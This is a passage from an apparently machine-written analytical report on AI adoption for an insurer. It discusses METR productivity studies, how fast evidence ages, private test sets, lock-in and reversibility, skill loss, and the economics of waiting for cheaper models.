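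The developers had used tools from February to June 2025. That August, METR started a second experiment with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks between them. METR (2026) estimated that AI changed the time per task as follows:

| Developers | Tools | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Original group | Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
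| Returning developers | Late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers | Late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with AI having made no difference. METR also considers the second experiment unreliable because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that more developers refused to join because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off others.

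Between 30% and 50% of those who did join said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks for which METR had ruled out AI. Another said that working the old way had become "like trying to get across the city walking". Some developers ran several agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they could not say how long each task had taken.

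The experiment therefore probably missed the people and tasks that gained most from AI. METR thinks AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year before, but calls its data only very weak evidence of how much more. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a 6% speedup overall. The speedup was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. A rough adjustment for the missing people and tasks raised the overall estimate to 20%, but TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favoured a large speedup.

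Secondary accounts can make old evidence look stronger than it is. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, reports that the second experiment left the estimate for the original group "essentially unchanged". But the estimate for the developers who returned changed from 19% slower with AI to 18% faster. An insurer that relied on the review would have missed the reversal and most of the reasons to doubt it.

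METR has since tried a design that does not ask anyone to give up AI. Its November pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave all participants eight hours to make the same program run faster and randomly assigned them to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. The pilot covered only one easily measured task and does not show how either group would have done without AI, but it suggests how far a study of one model can understate what people achieve with a later one.

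Speed on a task is also different from value to an employer. Developers with AI tools write much more code but do not release as much new software, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026).

The insurer could run into METR's recruitment problem too. Once adjusters are used to agents, they may refuse to work without them, or save difficult files for days when they have an agent. The insurer should therefore measure how long claims take and how often adjusters make mistakes before it introduces any agents. Later, it can randomly assign adjusters to the old or new version of an agent and give both groups the same claims.

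### Which findings last

*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) distinguishes *model age* from *claim currency*, because two conclusions from the same experiment can go out of date at different rates. Model age is the time between the release of the newest model tested and the publication of the result. Claim currency is how far a conclusion drawn from older models still holds after the models and tools have changed.

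Scores and rankings tend to go out of date fastest. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the problems on a test of fixing real software, and that GPT-5 solved 74.9%. The model doesn't account for all of the difference, because the surrounding tools and prompts also changed. Even so, a business using the older score would have badly underestimated the systems it could buy. Findings about trust, learning and workflow often last longer. The table uses invented findings to apply Iacono's four types of claim to the insurer.

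| Finding | How it may age | When to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents get 2% of small claims wrong | Quickly, after a major new model or a change of tools | At every model change |
| An agent costs 40p a claim and hands back one claim in 30 | Quickly, when the supplier changes its product or prices | When the version, price or access route changes |
| Agents confuse flood damage with burst pipes | At varying speed; errors may become rarer but stay of the same kind | By retesting examples of that mistake |
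| Adjusters check drafts less carefully after a month | Often slowly | When drafts improve a lot or adjusters' roles change |

Findings about people still depend partly on the model. If agents' errors fall from one draft in 20 to one in 100, an adjuster who finds fewer mistakes may stop looking for them, and an earlier study of adjusters who checked carefully would then no longer apply. Iacono proposes the four types as an aid to reporting, but has not validated them or estimated how quickly evidence generally goes out of date.

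METR's first experiment found a 19% slowdown, which was in doubt within a year. It also found that people overestimated AI's effect on their working time by an average of 40 percentage points, and this finding has remained useful. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR cited the earlier overestimation as one reason to doubt these reports. Its own staff, who knew that result best, reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group. METR knew of only one study that had compared people's estimates with measured times for the same work, so the size of the error with current tools is uncertain.

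Old evidence is not necessarily wrong, as Gringras and Salahshoor point out. They did not rerun any of the experiments in their audit, so they cannot say how many conclusions would change with a better model. The other audits do not answer this either. Iacono examined 40 recent publications and found only three that had clearly repeated some of their tests on a successor model. Iacono picked the 40 for variety, so the proportion may not be typical. Researchers have little evidence on how quickly conclusions about AI stop being true.

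A study's usefulness to the insurer depends on how closely the model tested resembles the one the insurer would install. If the insurer plans to buy last year's agent at a lower price, a study of that agent is still current, even if more capable ones have been released. A newer model may also do no better on a task that the old one already handled almost perfectly. Before dismissing a paper because it is more than a year old, the insurer should ask whether a better model could change the conclusion, and then whether a different conclusion would change its plan.

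### Keeping evidence current

The insurer can replace much of this guesswork by testing agents on its own work. Public rankings are a poor substitute for such tests. Hong reports that when Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, the two that lead its public index were among those that fell short.

The 2,000 past claims that the insurer could collect during a pilot would make a good private test set. Two adjusters should decide each claim separately and settle any disagreement before an agent sees it, because an error in the answer key would cause a correct answer to be marked wrong. The insurer also needs to keep the answers out of the supplier's training data, since a model that has seen them could score well from memory. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an audit by Balloccu and colleagues (2024), which found that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million benchmark samples to models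 in a single year. The contract should forbid the supplier from training on the test claims, and the insurer could reserve 500 of them for major decisions.

A fixed test set also becomes less representative as repair prices, policy wordings and types of fraud change. The insurer could replace 200 claims a year and report results separately for the claims it keeps. It could then compare agents over time without relying on ever older claims.

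Iacono thinks a full rerun after every release would be costly and often unnecessary for researchers, and suggests trying the new model on a small set of cases most likely to change the conclusion. The insurer plans to run all 2,000 claims before a new version handles live work, but it could use a small set to screen other suppliers' new models. It might choose 200 claims that are close to a payment limit, that have awkward wordings or that agents have got wrong before. The error rate on these claims would be higher than the department's overall rate, because the insurer would have chosen them for their difficulty. Researchers have not yet established whether such small sets predict the result of a full rerun.

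The insurer should run the old version again alongside the new one, because the same agent can give different answers to the same claim. Suppose the old version got 40 of the 2,000 claims wrong, and the new version gets 15 of those 40 right. If the old version gets 12 of the same 40 right on a second attempt, most of the apparent gain is due to chance. The insurer also has to look for new mistakes among the 1,960 claims that the old version got right.

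A statement such as "AI gets 2% of insurance claims wrong" will soon be misleading because it gives no date and doesn't identify the exact system. A better record would give "40 errors in 2,000 past claims", along with the model version, date, instructions, tools, reasoning setting and number of attempts. The product name alone is not enough. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 could pass requests to Opus 4.8 when they triggered its safeguards, so an insurer testing "Fable 5" on claims involving poisoning might partly have been testing another model. The record should also state what would prompt a new test, such as a new version, a change of tools or a fixed review date.

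The insurer could use a series of such records to estimate how fast models are improving, which it cannot do from a single study. If three successive models get 9%, 6% and 4% of its claims wrong, errors are falling by about a third each time, and the next model might get less than 3% wrong. Three results are a weak basis for a forecast, but they come from the work that the head of technology and the head of claims are arguing about.

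Retesting can be worth far more than it costs. In the earlier example, a study two generations old was about 73% reliable. If new tests brought this back to 90%, the insurer's expected value would rise from about £4.3 million to £5.3 million. Running 2,000 claims through an agent and having adjusters review the disagreements should cost much less than the £1 million difference. The insurer gets this benefit only while it can still change its plan, which may no longer be practical once it has paid for the integration and moved its adjusters to other jobs.

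## How far adoption can be undone

How easily the insurer can change course after deploying agents depends on how much it would have to undo. *Lock-in* means the costs that make it hard to leave a supplier, system or way of working after adopting it. Staged adoption and real options both rely on an organisation being able to step back. The insurer's table includes no exit costs, so an abandoned pilot loses only its £1 million budget. Suppose leaving costs another £0.5 million, mostly for the unexpired part of a contract. With only the Slow and Fast futures, Stage then beats Wait only when the chance of Fast is above 27%, up from 20%, and Commit overtakes Stage at 53% instead of 56%.

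Lock-in builds up through the contract, data and software connections, redesigned work, staff departures, faded skills and customers' expectations. The insurer could reverse some of these in a day, but others would take most of a year, however much it spent.

### Contracts, data and interfaces

The insurer can stop using the agents before its contract ends, but it still has to pay for them. Suppose a supplier charges £600,000 a year for a fixed three-year term, or £720,000 a year for a contract that the insurer can renew annually. The annual contract costs £360,000 more if the insurer stays for three years. It saves £1.08 million if the insurer leaves after one year, assuming the fixed contract would have required payment for the remaining two. The annual contract is cheaper on average if the insurer has more than a 25% chance of leaving after the first year.

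The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives customers in the EU some legal help in switching cloud services, and hosted AI agents would usually count. A customer has to give at most two months' notice. The provider then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can justify the delay on technical grounds. Switching could therefore take three months, or nine if it is technically difficult. From 12 January 2027, providers may not charge for the switch itself, though they can still charge a penalty for ending a fixed term early. A British insurer buying for its UK business would have to negotiate similar terms itself.

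The Act entitles customers to take their data to a new supplier, but it does not guarantee that the new supplier's agents will work as well. If the insurer switched, it would keep its claim files and record of past decisions but would have to rewrite the instructions it had tuned to one model. Software that can switch between models shortens this work and also raises upgrade capture. The insurer could test a replacement in days using its set of 2,000 past claims.

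### Redesigned work and staff who have left

The insurer can reverse a redesign more easily while the old process is still in use. In the staged plan, adjusters decide a random 5% of claims without drafts, which keeps the old forms, queues and access rights in use. If the insurer shut these down, rebuilding the old process might take months. Some staff may also resist going back, as METR found with developers who refused to work without AI.

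Job cuts are easiest to reverse before staff have left. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. In August it reversed the decision and admitted to Information Age that it had been wrong to think it no longer needed those jobs. The bank had said the bot reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this and brought a case to the workplace tribunal, according to People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles*. HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs* reports that the bank let the workers choose between staying, moving to another role and leaving.

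The reversal took only weeks because the bank could simply withdraw the notices. Even so, the union told The Nightly that the workers had spent those weeks not knowing whether they could pay their bills. The bank could also have easily prevented the dispute over the number of calls by agreeing with the union how to count them and waiting a few months for the figures before announcing any cuts.

Finextra reports that Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, went from 5,000 employees to 3,800 in a year by not replacing people who left, and that its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, wanted to get down to 2,000. In May 2025 he said that Klarna had given cost too much weight and that quality had fallen as a result. The company began testing a pool of remote workers who could log in when needed, so that customers could always reach a person. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses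 on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that Siemiatkowski hoped this pool would eventually replace the few thousand outsourced agents Klarna already used.

Klarna kept using its AI assistant, although many people remember the episode as a retreat from AI. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company was "very much still AI-first" and was still not replacing other staff who left. In 2024 Klarna said its assistant did the work of 700 employees. By early 2026 the figure was more than 850 full-time agents, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. These are Klarna's own numbers and don't measure quality, but they suggest that it added people alongside the AI instead of undoing the adoption. It could add them quickly partly because it had kept its outsourced agents.

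Two well-known reversals don't show how common reversals are, because adoptions that go smoothly rarely make the news. HM Revenue and Customs went from 3,000 Copilot licences in its trial to 32,000, and published accounts describe only expansion. The department gave Copilot to existing staff, who could go back to writing their own meeting notes if the tool failed.

The insurer would be in a weaker position than any of these organisations if it dismissed its adjusters and then lost its agents. In wider use, the agents handle up to 180,000 claims a year, or about 3,460 a week. Replacing them would take 35 adjusters, even if each handled 100 claims a week, the rate for small claims. If recruitment and training cost £15,000 a person, the total would be about £0.5 million. If hiring took three months and training another six, about 135,000 claims would arrive before the new adjusters were ready.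 Using contractors for those claims would add £1.35 million if they cost £10 a claim more than the insurer's own adjusters.

### Skills that fade

Adjusters who keep their jobs may still get worse at working without AI. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera and AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced the software, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the next three months, they did so in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they performed without the software, a fall of six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

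The study did not assign patients to the two periods at random, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall. If the centres tended to use the software on the patients most likely to have adenomas, the rate in the remaining patients would have dropped even if the doctors had lost no skill.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

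| Doctors | Before | With AI | After removal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group was significantly better or worse after losing it than before getting it. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth after losing the software were 0.93 times the odds before getting it (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate of 0.69 is outside that range, although the two studies' intervals overlap.

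The studies may conflict because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the loss of skill may be temporary. If so, the insurer's adjusters might perform worst on the day they lose the agents and recover over the following weeks.

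The Norwegian trial also has weaknesses. It excluded growths smaller than 5 mm, so it could have missed a decline in spotting those. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. There was no comparison group that never used AI, and doctors who were still learning may have improved enough with practice to hide any decline. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, even found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better than those who had not, but they studied only six doctors.

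Skills may also be harder to keep in claims work than in colonoscopy. A doctor who uses the software still watches the whole examination, whereas no adjuster looks at a small claim that an AI agent pays. Adjusters hired after the agent takes over small claims have no earlier skill in assessing them to recover.

The 5% sample gives adjusters some practice. Once the agents are in wider use, the sample comes to 9,000 claims a year. Two adjusters could handle that many, but then only those two would stay in practice. If the insurer shared the claims among 35 adjusters, each would decide about five a week. Nobody knows whether five is enough, but the insurer could find out by having every adjuster decide the same kind of test claims unaided twice a year and comparing their errors with a baseline from before the agents were introduced.

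### What customers come to expect

Once customers are used to a service, they may resent losing it more than they enjoyed gaining it. If AI agents pay windscreen claims within minutes, a return to adjusters who take a week will feel like a failure, even though customers used to accept that wait. An insurer that writes same-day payment into its policies makes adoption much harder to reverse. Most household and motor policies run for a year, so the insurer would have to keep the promise for up to twelve months after losing the agents.

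Klarna's promise that a customer can always reach a person creates the opposite constraint. If its AI later becomes good enough that few people ask for a human, Klarna will still have to staff the line or publicly break its promise. The insurer can avoid both problems by promising only what its adjusters could deliver without the agents, but it would give up a selling point that rivals may use.

### When a supplier or a government ends the service

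An organisation may also be forced to reverse course. Suppliers routinely retire old models. Anthropic's published policy has been to give customers at least 60 days' notice, which is enough time to test a successor on 2,000 claims. In June 2026, however, its customers got no notice. The US government's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, according to the company statement quoted by Willison (2026), and Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone that day.

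Many customers seem to have been moved to another model without doing anything. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026) reports that running sessions began to fail and new requests fell back to a different model. Fable 5 also disappeared from Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud platforms and from the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. A company that had bought Fable 5 through two cloud providers as a precaution would have lost access through both at once.

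An automatic switch keeps the service running, but with a model that the customer may never have tested. Suppose the insurer's agents get 1% of payments wrong and the substitute gets 3% wrong. The agents handle about 9,400 claims over 19 days of wider use, so the switch would cause nearly 190 extra errors. At £600 each, these would cost about £110,000. An insurer that had tested the substitute could have let it handle only the claims it was good at.

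Fable 5 came back on 1 July, but McCann (2026) warned businesses in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* not to expect a simple return to normal. Anthropic had added safeguards, and customers of the big cloud platforms had to wait longer. The insurer should therefore test a returning model as it would a new version.

The research firm Gartner pointed out that Fable 5 had been live for only three days, so this episode was a mild test. Losing a model at a day's notice after two years of building around it would be much worse, and nobody has yet had to do that.

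Many large companies have a partial fallback. The venture capital firm a16z found that 81% of enterprises use three or more families of models in 2026, according to DesignRush's *Fable 5 Shutdown Exposes Every Agency's AI Blind Spot*. But a company can use one model for marketing, another for code and a third for claims and still be unable to move its claims work to another model. Forrester's *Total Recall* recommends software that can reroute work between providers, fallback models tested in advance, and a list of every process that names a particular model. It also suggests that companies look at suppliers in other regions and at models they can run on their own computers. A second American supplier would be the weakest of these precautions for a British insurer worried about another US order.

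### How quickly an organisation can stop

Anthropic needed only hours to switch its models off, but its customers might take much longer to stop using them by choice. According to the consultancy Deloitte's *North American CFOs cite AI cost-governance gaps in third-quarter 2026 survey* (2026), most organisations would take at least several working days to halt their use of AI once spending exceeded its approved limit. In the previous quarter's survey of 200 finance chiefs at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion, Deloitte (2026) found that 43% were confident in their organisation's AI governance and 53.5% only somewhat confident.

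Deloitte sells advice on governance, and a finance chief may not know how fast the engineers could act in an emergency. Also, the question was about overspending, which is less urgent than wrong payments. Even so, if 5% of the agents' payments were wrong in wider use, a week's delay would cost the insurer about £104,000, and it would then have to trace the customers it had underpaid.

After pausing the agents, the insurer still has to hand claims back to adjusters, and even with an exit rule it won't know how long that takes until it tries. It could hold a drill each year, turning the agents off for a day without warning the claims team and timing how long adjusters take to start deciding claims again. The drill could also reveal problems, such as a forgotten password to the old system, before the insurer needs to exit for real.

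Reducing AI use is easier than ending it. ESG Dive reports that many business leaders who encouraged staff to use AI tools are now limiting the tools to fewer uses because of the cost. A company can cut back on a standalone chatbot by cancelling licences, but it can't do the same with a claims process that no longer works without AI agents.

### Scoring reversibility

Before each stage, the insurer can ask how long each layer would take to reverse if the agents became unavailable and adjusters had to take the work back. It can score each layer 0 for a week or less, 1 for up to a month, 2 for up to six months and 3 for anything longer. The overall score is that of the slowest layer, because the insurer is not back to normal until every layer has been reversed. Adding up the scores would be misleading, because six short delays running at the same time would score worse than a single nine-month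 delay.

The next table applies this to the insurer, using invented figures. The last row gives the cost of leaving, on top of money already spent.

| Layer | Checked drafts | Small claims | Wider use, adjusters kept | Wider use, 35 adjusters dismissed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Contract | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Data and interfaces | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Redesigned work | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Staff | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
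| Skills | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Customers | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Overall score** | **0** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| **Cost of leaving, £ million** | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.7 |

The contract scores 0 throughout because it affects only the cost. Staff and skills score 3 in the last column because the insurer would have to hire people and then train them, which would take nine months in total. The customer scores are for an insurer that has not promised same-day payment. If its policies included that promise, every plan in which agents pay claims would score 3.

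Using the agents for small claims gets the same score as using them more widely if the insurer keeps its adjusters, although wider use gives the agents far more work. Dismissing the adjusters raises the score to 3, even with the same agents and supplier. The insurer could therefore decide on the dismissals separately, with their own trigger, instead of including them in the business case for the software.

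To use the score, the insurer has to decide how long it could cope without the agents. If it could tolerate a backlog for a month, it can enter any stage that scores 0 or 1 and rely on being able to step back. For a stage that scores 2 or 3, it should either pay for a fallback or evaluate the stage as though it could never leave. The score depends on managers' estimates, which are likely to be optimistic, so the insurer should replace them with times from its drills once it has them.

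### What a fallback costs

The insurer could keep a second supplier's model connected and test each new version of it for £0.1 million a year. This would add £0.3 million to the three-year cost of Commit in every future. If the second model cut the loss in Withdrawn from £8 million to £4 million, it would be worth paying for whenever the chance of Withdrawn was above 7.5%. It would not help the insurer in Slow, where the supplier is still in business but the agents don't save enough.

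Adjusters are a more flexible fallback, because they can take over whether the model has disappeared or just performs badly, but they cost much more. At £50,000 each, 35 adjusters cost £1.75 million a year. They cut the cost of leaving by about £1.9 million, so keeping them purely as a reserve would pay only if the insurer had more than a 90% chance of leaving that year.

The reserve adjusters need not sit idle, however. If they can spend four-fifths of their time on work that is worth their pay, such as injury claims and audits, the reserve costs £0.35 million a year and is worth keeping if the chance of leaving is above roughly 19%. An insurer in its first year of wider use might well put the chance that high. After two years of good audits it probably would not, and it could let the reserve shrink as adjusters retire.

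## What delay costs and what early commitment costs

An insurer that waits needs no reserve of adjusters, because it has no agents to lose, but it forgoes whatever the agents would have saved. In the insurer's table, Wait yields £8 million less than Commit if AI improves rapidly. Advocates of early commitment think the true gap is wider, because a late starter may lose customers and skills that it can't buy back. Advocates of waiting think it is narrower, because AI will be cheaper and better next year and the early starter may have to rebuild its system.

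### The case for starting early

Advocates of early commitment argue that people learn to use AI mainly by using it, so a firm that starts next year will be a year behind however good next year's models are. Some of the best evidence comes from software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) accepted per engineer each month. The study covers 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and compares how each developer's output changed after they started using AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same.

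The company took ten months to roughly double its output, and the announcement itself had little effect. Developers produced about 12% more pull requests when they started using AI, and the gain grew with use, reaching 46% at April 2026 usage levels. An advocate of early adoption would say that a rival starting that month could have bought the same tools but would have lacked the practice.

The same figures suggest that a late starter could catch up quickly. The heaviest quarter of users gained about threefold from their first month with AI, before they'd had much practice. The average gain across all users was 32% after three months, 27% after six and 41% after nine. How heavily developers used AI seems to have mattered more than how long they had used it, though the heavy users may have had work that suited it.

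A better argument for starting early is that redesign takes time. He and colleagues recall that the large computer investments of the 1970s to 1990s raised productivity only alongside reorganised workflows, new skills and more decentralised decisions. The insurer would have to rewrite its procedures, retrain adjusters and agree new roles with them, and a better model would do little to speed this up. In *The cost of being half-hearted in AI*, an August 2026 opinion piece in TechRadar, Ciaran Cosgrave blames half-hearted adoption for disappointing returns. His opening example is Uber, whose president said its AI spending was becoming "harder to justify". People who favour waiting could use the same example, because Uber has more data and engineers than most insurers and still struggled to show a return.

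Delay may also lose customers to rivals, which the insurer's table leaves out. Suppose that in Fast, a year's delay would lose customers worth £2 million, and the nine months before wider use under Stage would lose £1.5 million. With only the Slow and Fast futures, Commit then beats Stage when the chance of Fast is above 48%, down from 56%. An insurer that put the chance at 50% would switch from Stage to Commit. The £2 million is a guess, which the insurer could improve by checking how many customers left the last time a rival cut its prices.

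Early starters collect data too, such as a record of every draft an adjuster corrected. This advantage is probably smaller than it sounds, because a waiting insurer can build a good set of test claims from its own past decisions without using agents.

### The case for waiting

An insurer that waits can learn from other organisations' mistakes for free. It can read how the Commonwealth Bank of Australia misjudged its need for call staff, and which savings did not appear in the UK government's Copilot trials. But those cases won't show whether an AI agent can read the insurer's own policy records.

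Early systems may also need rebuilding. The company that He and colleagues studied began recording its developers' use of the coding tool Cursor in February 2025, and had dropped it for another tool by February 2026. Agents at the centre of a claims process are harder to replace than a tool that each developer uses separately. If the insurer commits now and has to redo a third of its £9 million integration in the second year, it would pay £3 million that a later starter might avoid.

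The £3 million cost of the rebuild equals about eight months of benefits from the agents. In wider use, the agents handle 15,000 claims a month. If they save £30 a claim and errors cost £6 a claim, the net benefit is £360,000 a month. An insurer that waited a year to avoid the rebuild would forgo £4.3 million to save £3 million. If the agents saved only half as much, waiting would be the better choice.

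### How long falling prices justify waiting

The most precise argument for delay is that AI is rapidly getting cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. They tracked the cheapest way to reach fixed scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

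Suppose the insurer wants a model to read thirty years of closed claim files, once, to find money that other insurers still owe it. The job would cost £1 million in model use today. Each month, £50,000 of those debts becomes too old to collect. If the insurer waits *n* months,

total cost = £1 million × 13^(−*n*/12) + £50,000 × *n*

The first month's delay cuts the cost of model use by about 19%, or £192,000, in exchange for £50,000 of lost debts.

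| Months waited | Model use, £000 | Saved by the last month's wait, £000 | Debts lost so far, £000 | Total, £000 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1,000 | – | 0 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 808 | 192 | 50 | 858 |
| 3 | 527 | 126 | 150 | 677 |
| 6 | 277 | 66 | 300 | 577 |
| 7 | 224 | 53 | 350 | 574 |
| 8 | 181 | 43 | 400 | 581 |
| 12 | 77 | 18 | 600 | 677 |

The insurer should wait seven months, because the seventh month of waiting still saves slightly more than the £50,000 of benefit it loses, while an eighth would save less. It should keep waiting as long as 19% of the current cost is more than a month's lost benefit. If each month's delay lost more than £192,000, it should start at once. The exact month matters little, since waiting anywhere from five to nine months costs at most about £22,000 more than waiting seven.

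The insurer can do better by splitting the job if a tenth of the files contain half the expiring debts. Reading those files now costs £100,000. Waiting a month would save £19,000 of that but lose £25,000 in expired debts, so the insurer should read them today and leave the rest for ten months. This brings the total cost to about £456,000.

Prices fall at different rates. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a newly reached score falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate of 3.23-fold a year for one set of competition mathematics problems. The rate hardly affects how long the insurer should wait. The best wait is about six months at the fastest of these rates and seven at the slowest, because a faster fall saves more at first but leaves less to save later. The gain from waiting is about £580,000 at the fastest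 rate and £145,000 at the slowest.

Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for market costs. One reader of their article points out that finished work also requires retries, checks and human approval, and predicts that the total price will fall much more slowly. Another suspects that AI companies' losses explain part of the fall in prices, in which case prices could rise once investors want their money back.

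### Why total costs may not fall

Most of the insurer's integration cost is people's time. Suppose £0.5 million of the £9 million goes on using a model to convert old policy records, and £8.5 million on staff and contractors. A year's delay would cut the model cost to about £40,000. But if pay rose by 4%, staff and contractors would cost £340,000 more, so the insurer would save only about £120,000. AI may reduce the hours programmers need, but someone still has to find out what the old policies mean and persuade adjusters to work differently.

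Running costs give the insurer little reason to wait either. At 40p a claim, running the model on 180,000 claims a year costs £72,000. If that price fell 13-fold, the insurer would save £66,000 a year, less than one week's benefit from wider use.

AI bills can also rise while prices fall, because people use more AI. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending per developer on the coding tool Claude Code rose about twentyfold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856. Output per developer rose about 1.7-fold over the same months, so spending per pull request grew more than tenfold. The insurer's agents might likewise start by reading a claim form and end up reading the whole file and checking their work several times. If the price fell 13-fold but use rose 20-fold, the bill would rise by 54%. Buyers may also pay more for a newer model instead of paying less for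 one that meets the old standard.

Hindustan Times' *Spending on AI Is Becoming Almost Impossible for Businesses to Budget* (2026) reports that only 11% of nearly 400 businesses surveyed could forecast their AI spending accurately. The insurer could set a monthly cap for each task and require approval to exceed it.

### What firms have done so far

Some evidence suggests that firms delay investment when AI makes the future less certain. In *Awaiting the prompt?*, which Tewari cites, Gandhi, Kedia and colleagues (2026) report that firms whose workforces were more exposed to generative AI cut investment after a widely used AI assistant launched in late 2022. The researchers interpret this as firms using the option to wait.

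More recent evidence points the other way. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) measures firms' exposure to AI in September 2025 using an "AI beta". Firms with an AI beta one standard deviation higher later had about 9.6% higher capital spending, controlling for their spending the year before. Research and development spending showed no clear relationship with AI beta after controls. These results are compatible with the earlier finding because they concern a different period and a different kind of exposure. A company that builds data centres, for example, might have a high AI beta without having automated any of its own work. The insurer can't tell from either study whether the firms that waited or the firms that spent made the right choice.

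Many firms now use AI, but few use it deeply. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. They found that 69% of firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. A US government survey asks more narrowly whether firms use AI in a business function such as marketing or IT. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18% did between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Of the firms that did, 57% used it in three functions or fewer, according to TechInformed. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analysed the same survey and found that 66% of firms used AI to help people with tasks and only 2% reported cutting jobs.

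An insurer that has given its adjusters a chatbot is therefore in much the same position as most adopters. It has time to learn from the few firms that have gone further, although one of those firms could be a rival insurer.

### Late returns and the productivity J-curve

Returns on AI have been modest. Nine in ten of the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three. Other studies give very different results. Harvard's Belfer Center contrasts a 2025 paper by an MIT team, in which 95% of companies that invested in generative AI got no return, with a November 2025 McKinsey survey, in which 39% of companies reported a positive effect on operating profit. The McKinsey figure covers all kinds of AI, which explains some of the difference.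 *Top economist warns AI is giving ‘zero financial payoff’ to many firms* (Moore, 2026) reports the view that only technology firms are benefiting so far.

Advocates of early commitment explain early dips in productivity with the *productivity J-curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021), in which measured productivity falls after firms adopt a major new technology and rises later. Firms first have to spend time on training and redesign. Standard productivity measures include that time as a cost but don't count the improved processes as output.

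Suppose the insurer has 100 people deciding 200,000 claims a year, or 2,000 each. In the first year, ten of them prepare data and redesign the work while the other 90 decide 180,000 claims. Output per person falls by 10%, although this measure leaves out the value of the data and the redesigned work. In the third year, all 100 decide claims again and, with the agents' help, complete 2,400 each, 20% more than at the start. An insurer that judged the change after one year would have stopped too soon. One that started two years later would go through the same dip while its rival was already deciding 2,400 claims per person.

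However, the J-curve may not explain most of the weak returns so far. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and found that measured revenue gains lagged behind reported productivity gains, probably because revenue takes time to arrive. But they also found that adoption at most firms was shallow, consisting mainly of subscriptions. A firm that buys licences and changes nothing else has made little of the investment that is supposed to produce the J-curve's later gains, so it has little reason to expect them.

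An organisation can also use the J-curve to excuse any bad result, since a failing project and a promising one both look poor in the first year. The insurer can tell them apart by recording which improvements from the redesign should appear before revenue rises. If adjusters are no faster at handling each claim six months after their training ends, the insurer should doubt that the gains are merely late.

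### When activity rises faster than results

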